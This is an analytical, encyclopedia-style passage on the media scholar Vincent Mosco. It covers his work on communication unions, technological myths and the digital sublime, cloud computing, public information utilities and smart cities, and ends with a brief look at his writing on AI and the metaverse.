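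Workers with different jobs can also make poor partners. Salamon (2023), in *Converging Media Unions*, recounts that printers in the International Typographical Union organised 59 local unions for news writers between 1891 and 1923, and that most of those in the United States lasted less than five years. The printers were unwilling to change their rules on hours, seniority and apprenticeships to suit journalists, and in 1906 they voted to remove the writers.

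Recent growth in union membership doesn't settle the question. Salamon counts more than 7,500 news workers in the United States and Canada who unionised between 2015 and 2022, but some joined the CWA's NewsGuild (formerly the Newspaper Guild) and others joined the Writers Guild of America, East.

The evidence on contracts is mixed. Quebecor, a media company, locked out 253 employees of *Le Journal de Montréal* in January 2009, and Miller, in *Convergence wins*, describes a "humiliating" surrender two years later that eliminated 190 jobs. The employees' union belonged to a large Quebec labour confederation, but this backing was not enough. Quebecor kept publishing the newspaper without the locked-out employees, partly by using material from its other media businesses.

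Cablevision workers in Brooklyn did better. They voted to join the CWA in 2012 and won after a five-year fight, according to the publisher's description of Semel's *The Cablevision War* (2027), which is due out in April. Semel took part in the dispute.

A closer comparison is Hollywood, where the performers' unions that Mosco and McKercher had criticised for failing to merge did so in 2012. In 2023 the merged union struck for 118 days and won a first-year raise of 7 percent for most performers. The writers, whose guilds had stayed separate from other crafts, won 5 percent after their own strike.

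That is only weak support for merging. The performers settled after the writers and could build on what the writers had won. The two strikes also overlapped for more than two months, and each made the other harder for the studios to withstand. Unions can evidently get some of the benefits of a merger by striking at the same time. Mergers seem to help pay for long disputes, but it is unclear whether they raise members' pay.

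Mosco ended his 2008 article by asking whether these developments were a rebirth of North American labour activism or its "last gasps". He said in a talk, reported in Harvard Law School's *Harvard's Labor and Worklife Program looks at challenges facing workers in communications*, that merged unions had more money and influence, but that communication and knowledge unions had yet to merge successfully.

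### Wasko, Smythe and Fuchs

Janet Wasko was one of several graduate students at the University of Illinois who started a newsletter for critical media researchers in the late 1970s. They typed it, mimeographed it and posted it to a growing list of readers, she told Reissman (2023) in *After 41 Years, the Union for Democratic Communications Conference Returns to Philadelphia*. In 1981 the students and their readers formed the Union for Democratic Communications. Bettig and Heresco also date its first conference to 1981, but the poster for its first national conference gives the date as November 1982.

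The founders wanted academics to work with journalists, film-makers and activists, which is what Mosco meant by praxis, but they found this difficult. In 1990 Colleen Roach, a steering committee member, warned against becoming "just" an academic organisation, and in 1999 members were still worrying about the shortage of activists. By then only 100 of the 300 members had paid their dues.

The association's records also affect how much weight to give Mosco's Dallas W. Smythe Award, which Tracy calls the group's highest honour. The steering committee considered nominees' role in the association, availability and cost as well as their research or media work, so a founder who could attend the conference had an advantage. Mosco's research may well have deserved the prize anyway.

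Smythe, who taught the first university course in the political economy of communication, at Illinois, died in September 1992. Mosco, Wasko and Manjunath Pendakur edited *Illuminating the Blindspots* (1993) in his honour. The title refers to Smythe's 1977 article, in which he called communication a blind spot of Western Marxism. Mosco and McKercher later wrote that labour remained the blind spot of communication studies.

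Mosco's work with Fuchs began by accident, after both submitted papers on Marx to a 2011 conference in Istanbul. Mosco could not attend, but they started exchanging emails afterwards and decided to edit a special issue of the journal *tripleC*. Fuchs says he proposed a dull title and Mosco came up with "Marx is Back", which Mosco reused for a chapter of his memoir. The issue appeared in May 2012 with 29 contributions and about 500 pages, and the editors later expanded it into two books.

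Fuchs writes that the contributions convinced the editors that Marx was back. The contributions show that many scholars wanted to write about Marx, but an issue devoted to him was likely to attract people who thought he mattered.

In his own contribution, Mosco recommended Marx's journalism, in which Marx opposed censorship, and the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857–58. From the notebooks he drew the argument that knowledge workers are harder to control than manual workers because companies depend more on what they know and feel. This is plausible for an investigative reporter, who can take her contacts to another newspaper, but much less so for a moderator who works from a rulebook and whose employer can time every decision.

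## Books on technological myth, cloud computing and smart cities

Until about 2000, Mosco's evidence came mainly from companies, governments and unions. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), his main subject became the stories people tell about new technologies in speeches, magazines and bestselling books. He had studied some such stories before, when he compared forecasts about videotex with the record of who owned it, and in a 1990 article on the "mythology" of telephone deregulation.

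### Myth and the digital sublime

Mosco defined myths as "seductive tales containing promises unfulfilled or even unfulfillable" (quoted in Fuchs). The digital sublime is the awe people feel toward computers and networks when they believe these will overcome history, distance and politics.

Mosco credited the idea of a technological sublime to two historians. Leo Marx wrote about it in 1964, and David Nye later studied it in detail. According to Nye, a person looking up at a mountain feels overwhelmed by nature. A great bridge can overwhelm her too, but she may also feel proud that human beings could build it.

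Readers of Mosco disagree about whether a myth has to be false. Fuchs describes myths as fictitious and untrue, but Buchanan (2014), in a review of *To the Cloud*, writes that for Mosco they reveal basic truths about a society. Mosco is closer to Buchanan's reading in his conference paper *From Here to Banality* (2002), where he wrote that myths are more than false statements because they help people cope with the contradictions in their lives. For example, an office worker may be wrong to think her employer will let her work by email from a home by the sea, but her belief is good evidence that she hates commuting.

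### The end of history, geography and politics

Mosco found three myths about cyberspace, each announcing that something was over.

The myth of the end of history is the belief that a new age has begun and that the past is no guide to it. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, said people were leaving a world of atoms for a world of bits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to escape death by moving their minds into software. Mosco also included Francis Fukuyama, who fits less well because his book on the end of history was mainly about liberal democracy outlasting its rivals.

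The end of geography is the belief that distance no longer matters. The journalist Frances Cairncross called it the "death of distance". Cubitt (2004), in a review of *The Digital Sublime*, counters that Amazon still needs FedEx to deliver what its customers buy with one click.

The "end of politics" is the belief that networks will take power from governments and other institutions. Mosco associated it with the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler and the writer George Gilder. He also included in it the hope that missile defence would end the fear of nuclear attack.

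To show how popular such announcements were, Mosco searched for books published between 1998 and October 2002 that Harvard's library had received. He found more than a hundred that announced the end of something. Eight announced the end of the world, and others the end of baseball, homework or privacy. The list is weak evidence because he gave no figure for earlier decades and most of the books had nothing to do with computers. He acknowledged that the new millennium had inspired many of them.

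### Radio as a precedent

Mosco argued that people had said much the same about the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio (his best example) and television, and had then forgotten saying it.

In the 1920s the president of General Electric, which had a large stake in broadcasting, expected radio to bring perpetual peace. But the Episcopal bishop of Washington, who had no commercial interest in radio, also hoped it would make the twentieth century an age of brotherhood. *The New Republic* praised radio for letting politicians reach voters without "political middlemen". When the first radio courses began, another magazine forecast a "University of the Air".

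By about 1920, first the military and then large companies had begun lobbying to push amateurs and educators off the air. Advertising came later, and the mood changed. In 1927 *The New Republic* complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing," and by 1930 it thought American radio was going to waste. Lee de Forest, whose vacuum tube had helped make broadcasting possible, wrote to the broadcasters' 1946 meeting to ask, "What have you done with my child?" He had been just as hopeful about television, and in 1928 imagined it carrying lectures on solar physics and a weekly talk by a traffic policeman on careful driving.

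These quotations come mostly from inventors, executives and journalists, so they can't show how many people agreed. Mosco had somewhat better evidence about the telephone. The sociologist Claude Fischer interviewed people who had seen telephones arrive in the 1890s, and they still spoke of the phones with awe. People born only a few years later told him that telephones were "no big deal".

Mosco didn't conclude that these technologies were unimportant. He thought electricity had its greatest effects after it became ordinary and people stopped noticing it.

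### What failed promises can show

Repeated failed promises are a good reason to doubt the next one, but they don't prove it false. Whether it comes true depends largely on what it is about. At a New York banquet in 1868, a toastmaster said that Samuel Morse's telegraph had "annihilated both space and time" in sending messages. This was nearly true, since news that had taken more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship now took minutes, but the writers who expected the telegraph to end war were wrong.

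Promises about what a machine will do seem to come true more often than promises about how people will behave once they have it. Mosco mostly collected promises about peace, democracy and education, so his history gives good reason to doubt that the internet will end war but much weaker reason to doubt Kurzweil's forecast about minds in software. Radio's failure to bring peace has little bearing on that forecast, which depends on what computers and brain science can do.

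Some promises also come true later, or in another country. Britain's Open University, which grew out of Harold Wilson's plan for a "University of the Air", began teaching in 1971, partly through BBC television and radio. This supports Mosco's argument in one way, since a public institution did what American advertisers would not pay for. But it also means the enthusiasts of the 1920s were right about what radio could do.

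Mosco dismissed the promise of broadband too early. In 2002 he attacked the belief that customers would come if companies built fast internet connections. He cited a US government report from that September, according to which almost every American family could get such a connection but many saw no good reason to pay for it. By 2023 about four in five American adults had broadband at home. The companies that went bankrupt had expected this demand too soon.

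### Why myths matter even when they are false

Mosco answers these objections by arguing that a myth can change what people do whether or not it is true. For example, according to the publisher's description of *The Digital Sublime*, investors kept bidding up shares after the dot-com crash had begun because they believed that cyberspace was opening a new world, not because they were ignoring the laws of economics.

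This is plausible, but belief is hard to separate from other motives. An investor who thought talk of a new age was nonsense could still buy shares, hoping to sell them to a believer. Mosco also pointed out in 2002 that telecommunications companies had padded their forecasts and falsified their accounts, which would have misled even investors who had no interest in a new age.

Mosco's more direct evidence about policy is an open letter that Negroponte published in 1995 to Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Negroponte praised Gingrich for explaining the digital revolution and asked for bipartisan cooperation to "help (read: force)" other countries to deregulate and privatise their telecommunications. The letter shows that an influential believer in the story about atoms and bits attached a specific political request to it, but not that Gingrich acted on the request.

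A critic might also object that debunking discourages useful visions along with foolish ones. Somebody had to imagine the public library before a town could build one. Mosco defines a myth as an unfulfilled promise, but every proposal is an unfulfilled promise until someone carries it out, including the ones he later made himself. His definition needs a further test to separate a myth from a plan, such as whether its supporters can say who will pay and what would count as failure.

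Mosco recognized that debunking myths was easier than deciding what to do afterwards. He ended his 2002 paper with *The Wizard of Oz* and called exposing the wizard "child's play". He suggested finding out what information people need and meeting those needs with whatever technology works, but said he wasn't convinced anyone could manage it.

### The World Trade Center

The last chapter of *The Digital Sublime* is about the World Trade Center, which stood within walking distance of where Mosco grew up. He called it the "first genuinely utopian space of the information age", as quoted in Wegenstein's review of the book. The chapter shows how people with money and power gave a myth physical form by building on land that others were already using.

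The media scholar Cubitt thought this the richest part of the book. In his summary, the Rockefeller family promoted the towers as a world centre for financial services, and the project displaced a thriving district of small electronics businesses. In his view the buildings never made commercial sense, so government offices had to fill many of the floors. He concludes that myths can become realities.

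The towers' later finances complicate this account. By 2001 they were almost full, and that July the developer Larry Silverstein took a 99-year lease worth $3.2 billion. The project took decades to pay off and needed public money in the meantime, but private investors did eventually want it. The displaced shopkeepers are better evidence for Mosco's argument than the empty floors, because they were harmed whether or not the towers made money.

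Mosco also used the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the wars that followed to argue that time, space and power had "returned with a vengeance." These events are strong evidence that politics had not ended, but much weaker evidence on whether networks were changing it.

Wegenstein, a linguist and media scholar, thought Mosco treated computing as a set of stories and paid too little attention to its physical side, including people's bodies. Much of his next book on technology was about buildings, electricity and diesel fumes, which partly addressed her criticism.

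### *To the Cloud*

Cloud computing means storing and processing data on distant computers, usually ones that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft owns. In *To the Cloud* (2014), Mosco again studied the stories used to sell a technology, this time in advertisements, blogs, consultants' reports, lobbying and trade shows, and then compared them with the industry's costs. He likened data centres to the factories of an earlier age, although the word "cloud" suggests something weightless.

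He made four main charges:

- **Ownership:** In Litwin Books' *Interview with Vincent Mosco about his new book*, he said that Amazon and a handful of others dominated the industry and used predatory pricing to drive out competitors.
- **Energy:** Data centres need power day and night, and backup when the supply fails. Sullivan (2014), in a review of *To the Cloud*, repeats the book's example of Quincy, Washington, where Microsoft ran diesel generators for more than 3,000 hours in 2010. That figure probably adds together the hours of many generators.
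- **Surveillance:** People moved files from their own computers to companies that earn money by analysing them. Governments used the same companies, and in 2013 news sites reported that the CIA had given Amazon a $600 million cloud contract.
- **Jobs:** A firm that rents computing from Amazon needs fewer technicians of its own, so Mosco expected the cloud to eliminate many jobs in information technology.

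Mosco's forecast about jobs was the least accurate, at least over the next decade. He seems to have been wrong about the industry as a whole, since employment in American computer and mathematical occupations grew by roughly a third between 2014 and 2023. The number of network and systems administrators, whose work is closest to what he had in mind, did fall, so he seems to have been right about who would lose work.

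Mosco's interviewer asked what the cloud had changed, since concentrated ownership, pollution and surveillance were problems of the internet in general. The same objection applies to most of the list. Mosco agreed that the problems were old, but said the cloud "deepens and extends" them. This is a reasonable answer about surveillance, because a company that holds millions of people's files can search them in ways that nobody could search millions of separate hard drives.

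In the book, Mosco also criticized what he called digital positivism, the belief that large amounts of data and the correlations in them can replace theory, history and other ways of knowing. For example, a hospital's records might show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often. The drug could be killing them, or doctors could be giving it only to the sickest patients. To tell which, someone has to know how the doctors decide who gets the drug.

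### Reviews of *To the Cloud*

Reviewers mostly praised *To the Cloud*, especially the chapters on marketing and on the industry's harms. Buchanan recommended it to every communication scholar, but she had earned her doctorate at the Carleton school where Mosco used to teach. Popescu (2015) criticized the book in the most detail, even though the review appeared in the journal of an association Mosco had helped to found.

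Popescu found the history chapter poorly organised. Mosco included Soviet economic planning and Cybersyn, a computer project from Salvador Allende's Chile, among the cloud's forerunners. Popescu doubted that these had inspired today's cloud in the same way as time-sharing, an older practice in which many users share one computer. She also wanted a history of virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several separate ones. Her objection is right if the chapter is meant to explain where the cloud came from, but Mosco used Chile and the Soviet Union to show that people had once imagined large computer systems serving public purposes.

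Popescu and Sullivan both disliked the ending of *To the Cloud*, where Mosco discussed clouds in a play by Aristophanes, the medieval religious text *The Cloud of Unknowing* and David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas*. Sullivan called the connection forced. Fink (2016) disagreed in a review of the book, and thought *The Cloud of Unknowing* raised a good question about whether more information ever makes people wiser. It is a good question, but Mosco could have asked it without discussing that text.

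Popescu's more serious criticism was that Mosco needed a fuller account of digital positivism, less dependent on a single much-criticised book, *Big Data* by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier. Many statisticians also warn against reading causes into correlations, so Mosco needed to show how widespread digital positivism was among people who work with data.

### Public information utilities

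Mosco proposed treating information services as a utility, like water or electricity. Computer scientists had discussed a "computer utility" in the 1960s, and he revived the idea in *To the Cloud*. He developed it in *Becoming Digital* (2017), a book about what happens when companies combine the cloud, data analysis and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections).

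Under the proposal, which Fuchs quotes at length, citizens and their representatives would decide how to use public data. They could give it to schools and health authorities, or license it to companies for a fee. Everyone would have equal access to open networks, and the public would control social media platforms. Mosco thought this would also require breaking up the largest technology companies, restoring privacy and guaranteeing a basic income.

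Under Mosco's scheme, a city whose buses record how many people board at each stop would own those records. Its planners could use them to add buses, and a company that wanted them for a travel app would have to buy a licence.

Mosco's precedent was electricity. Private companies at first decided who would get it, until citizens and social movements demanded public utilities with affordable rates. The comparison works fairly well for storage and network connections but badly for social media, because electricity is the same whoever supplies it, whereas whoever runs a social platform influences what people read. Mosco knew that governments could abuse this power, and he warned against a digital world run by corporations and intelligence agencies. He did not say how a public platform would keep the government of the day from interfering.

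He also left open how much the public would own. Buchanan notes that many older utilities were government-regulated private companies. Regulating Amazon would be a far smaller change than replacing it with a publicly owned service, and evidence that one approach works wouldn't show that the other would.

### Smart cities and Barcelona

A smart city uses sensors, networks and data analysis to manage things like traffic, energy and policing. In *The Smart City in a Digital World* (2019), Mosco criticised projects run by states and corporations and preferred ones led by citizens, with Barcelona as his example. He also compared the promises about smart cities with older visions of the ideal city, including those of Ebenezer Howard and Le Corbusier.

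Barcelona is a concrete example of public control. In 2016 its city government launched Decidim, an open-source website where residents could propose and debate measures. The government also began writing contracts that gave the city rights over data its suppliers collected. A city can take these modest steps without breaking up any large company.

However, "citizen-led" overstates the role of residents, because elected officials and their staff started much of this work. Residents with time and an interest in politics are also the most likely to use such a website. The mayor behind the programme, Ada Colau, lost office in 2023, so its future depends partly on successors who may care less about it. Barcelona shows that a city can try Mosco's approach, but one favourable example is not enough to judge how often it would succeed.

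Mosco closed the book with a manifesto of ten principles. It says that data from a smart-city project should belong to the people it describes, and that anyone should be able to refuse to share it without being punished. The right to refuse would be hard to apply to a camera at a street crossing, which records everyone who walks past.

### Artificial intelligence and the metaverse

Mosco wrote about AI most directly in *The Laboring of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a three-page review of *The Robotic Imaginary* by Jennifer Rhee, a professor of English. Many of the review's claims are Rhee's, including her argument that assistants such as Siri and Alexa continue an old habit of undervaluing care work and treating it as women's work.

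Mosco agreed with Rhee that AI makes it more important to keep the concept of the human. He warned that airport security and other surveillance systems are often built on the assumption that everyone expresses emotion the same way, and that they reproduce racial and gender stereotypes as a result. He also thought that decisions about AI should draw on novels, films and art as well as engineering and economics.

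His strongest criticism was that Rhee had understated the harm done by military drones. He wrote that President Obama had approved 542 strikes outside declared battlefields, which killed 3,797 people, and he also described second strikes aimed at rescuers. But human operators flew these drones and fired their missiles, so the figures are better evidence about remote warfare than about AI.

Mosco referred in the review to "technology that threatens humanity", but he was writing about dehumanised work and war. He did not discuss AI alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or catastrophic risk from AI. Anyone who describes the excitement over chatbots as a digital sublime is extending his idea, and their conclusions shouldn't be attributed to him.

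He also lectured on AI and the metaverse at Fudan University's annual summer school, which he co-directed. The metaverse is a proposed network of shared virtual spaces that people would enter with headsets or screens. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to promote it. The subtitle of Mosco's article *Into the Metaverse* (2023) lists technical challenges, social problems, utopian visions and policy principles, much the same mix of topics as in *To the Cloud*.
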